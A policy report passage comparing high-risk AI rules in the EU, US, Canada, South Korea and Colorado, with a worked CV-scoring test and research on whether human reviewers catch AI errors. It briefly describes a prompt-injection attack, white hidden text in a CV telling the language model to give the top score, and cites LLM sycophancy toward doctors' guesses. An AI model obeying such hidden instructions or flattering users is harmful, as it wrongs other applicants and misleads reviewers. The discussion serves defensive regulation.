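- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- assessments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- the operation of transport
- public bodies' decisions about services and charges
- the evaluation of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

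South Korea's government can add high-risk areas by decree, without returning to parliament. The European Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas, so South Korea could respond more quickly to a harm in a new field, such as companion chatbots.

The decree accompanying South Korea's Act lists the factors to weigh in a doubtful case: the area of use, the effect on fundamental rights, the severity and frequency of the risk, and the particular features of the field. These resemble the factors in the EU's Article 7, but South Korea applies them to individual systems.

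A company must first review its own system, as in the EU, but it can also ask the science ministry to confirm whether the system is high-impact. This helps companies that are unsure, and it lets the ministry see borderline products early. Because the request is voluntary, it does little about companies that would rather not find out whether their system is high-impact.

The South Korean ministry's guidelines give weight to whether a person intervenes in the final decision. South Korea differs from the EU and the US on this point. When the Act took effect, officials suggested that very few services then in use would qualify, with highly automated vehicles the clearest case. This approach spares companies whose staff really make the decisions. A company can also benefit from adding a reviewer who agrees with every output, unless the ministry examines what that reviewer does.

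### Colorado: a law replaced before it took effect

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI but replaced it before it applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the original, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to, or the terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so almost any CV score would qualify. The law exempted narrow procedural tasks, much as the EU does.

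Its main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, where a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as age, race or disability. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from it. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. They had to tell people when they used such a system to make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, they had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

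Supporters argued that people cannot protect themselves from discrimination they can't see, so the companies that build and use the systems should look for it. Business groups objected to the cost, especially for small firms, and to the uncertainty about what "reasonable care" required. When Polis signed the law, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

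By then the law also had opponents outside the state. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump criticised it and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued Colorado in federal court, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, objecting that the law forbade some kinds of discrimination but made an exception for uses of AI that aim to increase diversity.

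In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It drops the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps the duties to inform people and let them respond. Developers must give deployers documentation about the tool. Deployers must tell people that the tool is being used. After an adverse decision, they must also explain the tool's role, let the people affected correct inaccurate data and give them a route to human review.

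The case for the change is that a rejected applicant gains more from an explanation and a review of the decision than from an assessment that stays in the employer's files. Companies also know what they have to do, whereas under a duty of reasonable care they have to find out in court. Existing anti-discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

Critics can reply that notices help one person at a time, while discrimination is often visible only across a group. A 58-year-old applicant who learns that the tool gave a low score for "recent training" can contest that score, but has no way to see that the tool rejects people over 55 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. The employer could see this, but the new law no longer requires the yearly assessment that would have made it check. This argument seems the stronger of the two, at least for tools that process thousands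 of applications, though it supports a duty to test for discrimination more clearly than it supports the whole 2024 law.

### The CV-scoring tool under each test

The tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 is high-risk in the EU because it profiles them. Under the other tests, the result can depend on how the employer uses the score. The table compares an employer that reads only the ten highest-scoring applications with one whose recruiters assess every application themselves and record their own reasons. For the US and Canada, the employer is a federal agency or department.

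| Test | Reads only the top ten | Assesses every application |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | High-risk |
| US federal agencies | High-impact | Probably not high-impact, if the agency documents why |
| Canada | Covered, at a level that depends on the score | Covered, at a level that depends on the score |
| South Korea | Probably high-impact | Possibly not high-impact |
| Colorado, 2024 law | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
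| Colorado, 2026 law | Covered | Depends on whether the score still influences recruiters |

The disagreement is clearest in the right-hand column. In the EU, the employer's care does not change the classification. A US agency could rebut the presumption if its officials can trace the scores and really do reach their own conclusions. South Korea might reach a similar result because people make the final decision. Colorado's 2024 law would probably have applied because the score could alter the outcome. Under the new wording, the employer could argue that the score did not alter the outcome, but that argument would be weak if recruiters saw the score before they read the application.

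These differences affect who can classify the tool. An EU provider can do so before selling it. A company that sells the same tool to two US agencies cannot say whether it is high-impact, because one agency may rely on the tool's scores while the other checks them.

Canada's answer differs in another way. The tool is in scope under both workflows, and the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process* allows managers to use such scores only if they can explain the criteria and how they used the results. The guide's examples of inappropriate use include a tool that ranks CVs on hidden criteria, which managers could not explain.

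Even if it is in scope, a CV-scoring tool would need about 86 of the 169 points, after any deduction, to reach Level III and count as high-impact in Canada. The study-permit system had 58 before its deduction. A CV-scoring tool might well score higher, because its reasoning can be harder to explain and a low score can keep someone from getting a job, but it would need about 50% more points than the study-permit system had. A Canadian department could therefore quite plausibly give a "moderate impact" rating to a tool that the EU would classify as high-risk.

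## What must be in place before and during high-risk use?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has duties that begin during design and last as long as customers use the system, while the deployer has fewer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the risks these duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

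### Before release

The provider starts with risk management under Article 9. It identifies how the system could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, reduces the risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This should catch obvious dangers before release. The provider must try to design a risk out before turning to controls, warnings and training. Although foreseeable misuse does not affect whether a system is high-risk, the provider must also plan for it. For example, a recruiter using the CV-scoring tool might sort applicants by score and never look past the first page.

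The data-quality rules are meant to stop a system from learning distorted patterns. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a chain has mostly hired men as night managers, a tool trained on its past decisions may learn to prefer men. To check for some kinds of bias, a company needs sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which data-protection law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the European Parliament and Council have now extended that permission to deployers.

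Technical documentation and logs both help people investigate a failure. The documentation describes the system's design, data, tests and known limits. The provider must complete it before release and keep it for ten years. Logs are automatic records of what the system did in use. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the documentation can show how the hiring tool weighs experience, but only a log can show which version scored that CV. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so the record may no longer exist if an applicant complains after a year.

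The instructions for use should prevent customers from relying on a system in conditions it can't handle. They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For example, an employer who plans to use a CV tool to hire accountants needs to know if the provider tested it only on shop-floor jobs. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it.

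Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks. An applicant can easily attack a CV tool by adding white text on a white background that tells the language model to give the highest score. A system that keeps learning also needs protection against feedback loops. If recruiters interview only high scorers, the tool never receives evidence that it was wrong about anyone else.

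A quality management system sets out this work in written procedures and names the people responsible, so that safety does not depend on one engineer being careful. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified version.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which should catch missing or inadequate safeguards before anyone relies on the system. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself. The Act currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems among the listed uses, while products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws. Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Registration makes it harder to sell a high-risk system without the authorities or the public knowing about it.

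### After release

Because some faults appear only in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, and correct or withdraw the system if it does not comply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. If it publishes on that date, providers of listed systems will have three months before their duties begin.

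A provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread breach of rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports let the authority connect incidents that look isolated to each customer.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a CV tool could qualify. But the discrimination may go unnoticed, and therefore unreported, unless the provider or the employer compares results across groups.

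### What the deployer must do

A sound system can still do harm if used badly, so the organisation using it, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, choose suitable input data where it controls that data, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls. If it suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority.

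Other duties are meant to keep people informed about decisions that affect them. The deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

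Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They have to describe how and how often they will use it, whom it could affect, what harm it could do to those people, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment should reveal dangers in the local setting that a provider could not have foreseen.

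The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-scoring tool would have to make the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not. The chain would probably still need a data-protection impact assessment, which partly overlaps with it. Even so, the exemption is hard to justify by risk, because a mistake harms an applicant just as much when the employer is a supermarket.

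### What US agencies and South Korean companies must do

Vought sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, arrange human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and take account of feedback from users and the public. If an agency can't see a vendor's code or data, it must still test the product, for example by sending it sample cases and observing the outputs.

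The impact assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and cover data quality, costs and effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk, and that official must sign. The reviewer can't stop the project, but an official who has received the comments will find it hard to claim ignorance later. The EU requires no comparable review for a private company's CV-screening tool.

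Pilot projects are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. Participants must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption lets agencies gather evidence before they invest in the full process. But Vought sets no maximum length or number of participants, and even in a three-month trial, a wrong score can keep a real applicant from getting a job.

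Waivers can last longer than pilots. The Chief AI Officer must personally approve each waiver, reconfirm it every year, and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days.

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services that use it, to have a risk management plan, protect users, provide human supervision and keep documents that show what they did. They must also be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training.

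| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | South Korea, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Continuous risk management | Impact assessment | Risk management plan |
| Testing | Metrics and thresholds set in advance | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | No separate duty |
| Records | Technical documentation and logs | Impact assessment file | Documents on safety measures |
| Human control | Designed by the provider, staffed by the deployer | Oversight, operator training and a fail-safe where practicable | Human supervision |
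| After launch | Monitoring and incident reports | Monitoring; unsafe or non-compliant use must end | No separate duty |
| Affected people | Notice and explanation | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Explanation and user protection |
| Independent check | Some biometric systems and products | A reviewer inside the agency | No separate duty |

### How a duty becomes a test

"Appropriate accuracy" is too vague to test, so in the EU, technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI prepares the drafts. National standards bodies comment on each draft and normally vote on the final text. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the published standard against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately.

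Once the standard is cited, an authority must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other methods but must show that they are good enough.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It covers systems as different as CV tools and water pumps, so a single number would make little sense. The provider of a CV tool must therefore decide how large a difference in results between men and women is acceptable, write the figure down and test against it. An authority can check whether the provider met its own limit much more easily than whether the limit was strict enough.

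So far the Commission has cited one standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. The standard therefore helps a company plan and document its tests, but doesn't establish whether a particular CV tool treats applicants fairly.

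The European Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still in development in October. In July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment. Those on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, with public consultation due in September. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, also lists unfinished standards on transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment. The bias and data standards probably matter most for a CV tool, and they were among the furthest behind.

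To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if national bodies supported it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) notes that comments on such a draft could be addressed only in the next version. A known weakness could therefore remain in the first edition, which providers may already be using to show that they comply. The quality-management standard still went through a final vote.

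Outsiders also struggle to see who shapes the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that it could not release the committee's minutes to the public for reasons of data protection and copyright. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because choices about how to measure bias can affect people's rights as much as the wording of the law does.

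### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and many member states had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements they needed. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original timetable would add unjustified costs, so they moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

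Without standards, each provider would have had to interpret the duties itself, and national authorities might then have disagreed. But the delay means applicants, borrowers and patients must wait longer for safeguards that lawmakers agreed on in 2024. The new dates are also fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

A grace period could delay protection much further. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before its deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Suppose one company launches a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. Only the competitor has to comply from the start. The first company also has a reason to avoid major changes to its tool, including changes that would make it safer.

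### The file for a CV-scoring tool

For a tool that does have to comply, the provider would need:

- a risk file that covers, among other things, unfair scores, hidden instructions in CVs and recruiters who read only the top of the list
- a description of the training data and its gaps
- technical documentation, a test plan and test results
- logs that record the tool's version and the events needed to trace a problem
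- instructions that give the tool's accuracy and limits
- written quality procedures, a signed declaration and a database entry
- a plan for monitoring the tool and reporting incidents

The supermarket chain would keep a smaller file. It would contain the names and training records of the people who oversee the tool, the notice to applicants, the logs, the results of the chain's own monitoring and, probably, a data-protection assessment. The chain would also need a way to answer rejected applicants who ask for an explanation.

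The test results are the most informative part of the provider's file. In this invented example, the provider takes 2,000 old applications that it did not use in training. Three recruiters judge each one without seeing the score, and the majority decides whether the applicant is suitable. The tool recommends everyone who scores 70 or more. Before the test, the provider sets three pass marks:

- The tool and the recruiters must agree on at least 85% of applications.
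- The share of women it recommends must be at least 80% of the share of men, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978.
- The shares of suitable men and suitable women it misses must differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,200 | 800 |
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 240 | 130 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 90 | 60 |
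| Share of all applicants recommended | 27.5% | 23.75% |
| Share of suitable applicants missed | 20% | 35% |

Agreement: (240 + 810 + 130 + 540) ÷ 2,000 = 86%, a pass

Ratio of recommendation rates: 23.75 ÷ 27.5 = 0.86, a pass

Difference in suitable applicants missed: 35 − 20 = 15 points, a fail

The figures 810 and 540 are the numbers of unsuitable men and women whom the tool correctly did not recommend. A tool that recommended nobody would be 75% accurate, because 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants were unsuitable, so an accuracy of 86% is less impressive than it sounds. The second result also looks reassuring, and only the third shows that the tool misses a much larger share of the suitable women than of the suitable men. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 23 percentage points.

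Suppose the provider finds that the tool penalises career breaks, removes that factor and repeats the test on new applications with the same numbers of men and women. The tool now misses 21% of suitable men and 24% of suitable women. The gap of 3 points is below the limit, but the interval runs from 4.5 points in women's favour to 10.5 points against them. The tool passes if the limit applies to the measured gap and fails if it applies to the upper end of the interval, and the provider should decide which to use before the test. Under the stricter reading, the provider would need about 28,000 applications to show that the true gap was below 5 points when the measured gap was 3.

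The test also treats the recruiters' judgement as correct, so if they undervalue women, a tool that copies them will appear accurate. The provider could check this by following up the people the chain hired, but it would learn nothing about rejected applicants.

### Do the duties produce safety or paperwork?

Critics argue that a company can produce all these documents and still sell a harmful tool. The company chooses its own limits, runs its own tests and, for most listed uses, approves the result itself. For example, it could set the limit for missed applicants at 20 points instead of 5 and pass the first test above. Small companies may also spend money on documentation instead of better data.

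Defenders reply that outsiders can't check an unwritten promise. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) makes this case for EN 18286, describing it as a way to turn legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. A written limit of 20 points at least gives an authority something to challenge. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the provider to run several tests and report only the one the tool passed.

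There is no direct evidence on whether the EU's high-risk duties reduce harm, because they do not apply yet. Surgical checklists offer a comparison. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals where checklists had become a general requirement and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals, and Ontario's death rate was already low, but the contrast supports the critics' concern that people can complete a required form without changing how they work.

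The defenders' best evidence is a case in which testing groups separately exposed faults that companies were able to fix. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested facial-analysis products from three companies after an earlier audit had published their error rates by sex and skin type. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group.

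But outsiders ran that audit and published the results, whereas a CV-tool provider will usually test its own product and show the full file only to an authority that asks for it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the duty to test by group than for the documentation as a whole. The AI Act would probably protect applicants better if providers had to publish the results of these tests and the limits they set beforehand.

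## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review catches some of an AI system's errors, but when researchers planted wrong outputs in experiments, reviewers missed many of them, even when they were professionals and free to disagree. Most of the rules described so far depend on such reviewers. If a CV-scoring tool gives low scores to a third of the suitable women, their chance of an interview depends on a recruiter noticing the error.

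### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
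- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It addresses automation bias only by requiring that the system be supplied to the deployer in a form that enables reviewers "to remain aware" of the tendency. An on-screen notice might meet this requirement, but reviewers who know about the bias can still give in to it.

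A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would miss 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. The benefit shrinks if the second person sees the first one's answer, or if both have to work from the same blurred image. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, where a false match can lead to an arrest, and in migration, border control and asylum.

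*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist of questions about hiring tools, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether reviewers can correct a CV that the software misread. The checklist also mentions "frictional AI", which makes users do a little more work before they accept an output. The questions are sensible, but a company could answer yes to all of them without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

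### Two earlier warnings

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who checks its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

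Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than the person alone when the person was. This suggests that a reviewer adds most when they have knowledge the system lacks.

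Neither work shows that removing the reviewer would make a bad tool safer. A recruiter who catches a third of the errors is better than no reviewer, as long as the employer does not buy a worse tool because the recruiter is there. More recent experiments show more clearly what reviewers catch, including when a language model gives the advice.

### Hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five CVs. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one group.

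Without AI, participants favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices closely matched its preferences, with no significant difference.

The candidates were equally good, so no single choice was wrong and the experiment could not measure what share of errors people catch. The participants were not professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not clearly do better than the others.

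Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

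The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The European Commission, whose research centre ran the study, concluded in a summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

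Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected much of the AI's advice but did not single out the discriminatory advice. An employer who counts overrides would see many and could wrongly conclude that oversight was working.

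The tasks probably explain part of the difference between 90% and 55%. Wilson's participants had four minutes and no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so the recommendation could easily decide their choice. Gaudeul's participants could compare applicants by education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about which of these mattered.

### Benefits, child protection and the courts

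*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult questions about food benefits, such as whether a client must report a cash gift from a relative as income. A control group of 31 worked without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance and made between 0 and 21 of them wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

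A wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the questions they found easiest without help. Many of them must have known the right answer and abandoned it. They also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly, though that was higher than the 22% for those without help.

Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate scored 76%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. But nobody knows in advance that a chatbot will be that accurate. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 76% to 82% of the same sets of questions correctly, so a reviewer would need to catch errors in about one in five of its answers.

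In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff rated it highly, and the results looked much better than past records. But its users were neither faster nor better than colleagues who worked without it in the same trial, which is a reason not to judge such tools by their popularity. The trial doesn't show how many errors staff would have caught, because the researchers planted none.

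The most encouraging result comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave some workers access to an algorithm to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29%, and Black children came under less surveillance. The algorithm drew workers' attention to other information, which they examined more closely, so they added to its assessment instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The experiment measured outcomes for real children, so it is strong evidence that people and algorithms can work well together, but it is weaker evidence that people catch an algorithm's errors, since decisions could have improved mainly because its advice was good.

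Evidence from the courts is harder to interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. A judge who stops following a tool may be catching its errors or ignoring good advice, and the drift alone doesn't show which. Researchers can't ethically settle this by planting errors in real cases, because an error could send a defendant to jail.

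### Medical diagnosis

Researchers can plant errors more easily in invented or old medical cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
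|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the share of errors caught. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with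 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

That average covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on those. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with faulty advice would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level.

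Experience helped more in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors training in breast imaging. When researchers deliberately made the AI's risk estimate wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic accuracy dropped sharply among early trainees but held steady among advanced ones.

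Review can also work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant invented details. Cardiologists who used the model usually spotted such details, and they made fewer errors overall with its help. But because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' reports, it leaves out any invented details that they all missed. They also described many of these errors as mild. In one, the model mentioned a heart scan feature that was not in the scan report, which a doctor with the report can check quickly.

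These results support Green's doubt that reviewers can do what the rules expect, but they don't suggest that review is useless. Reviewers seem to do best when they have their own evidence and enough expertise to use it, and worst when the AI's answer is plausible and they have little other evidence.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A recruiter who spends one minute on each of 5,000 applications needs 83 hours to check them all. A reviewer under that kind of time pressure has a strong incentive to accept the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

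Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. In most of the experiments above, researchers planted errors in a large share of cases, up to half in the trial with Pakistani doctors. Reviewers of a more accurate system may therefore be less alert than these participants. But doctors treating a real patient can order another test, and they may take more care than with an invented case.

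A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, concludes that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. Even if so, they can be safer overall. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error still falls, from 1% to 0.5%.

Many reviewers have no independent information, like the US official who cannot trace an "overall fit" score. A language model can also give a false second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that if a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may agree and the doctor may take that as confirmation. The same article cites evidence that wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist, so part of the problem is deference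 to advice in general.

Reviewers may lose the skill they need, or never acquire it. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* calls these risks "deskilling" and "never-skilling", and cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. That result shows that inexperienced reviewers can miss AI errors, but not that AI caused their lack of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. After four Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

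Finally, a reviewer can be blamed for a system they barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. A recruiter who overrides a high score and hires someone unsuitable will have to explain why, whereas one who follows the score can point to the tool. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues said that they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

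### Which designs help?

Experimental evidence directly supports warning reviewers about doubtful outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three models from different families supplied the case ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

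The trial doesn't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. The lights also depend on other models detecting the error. If they all make the same mistake, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust the diagnosis more.

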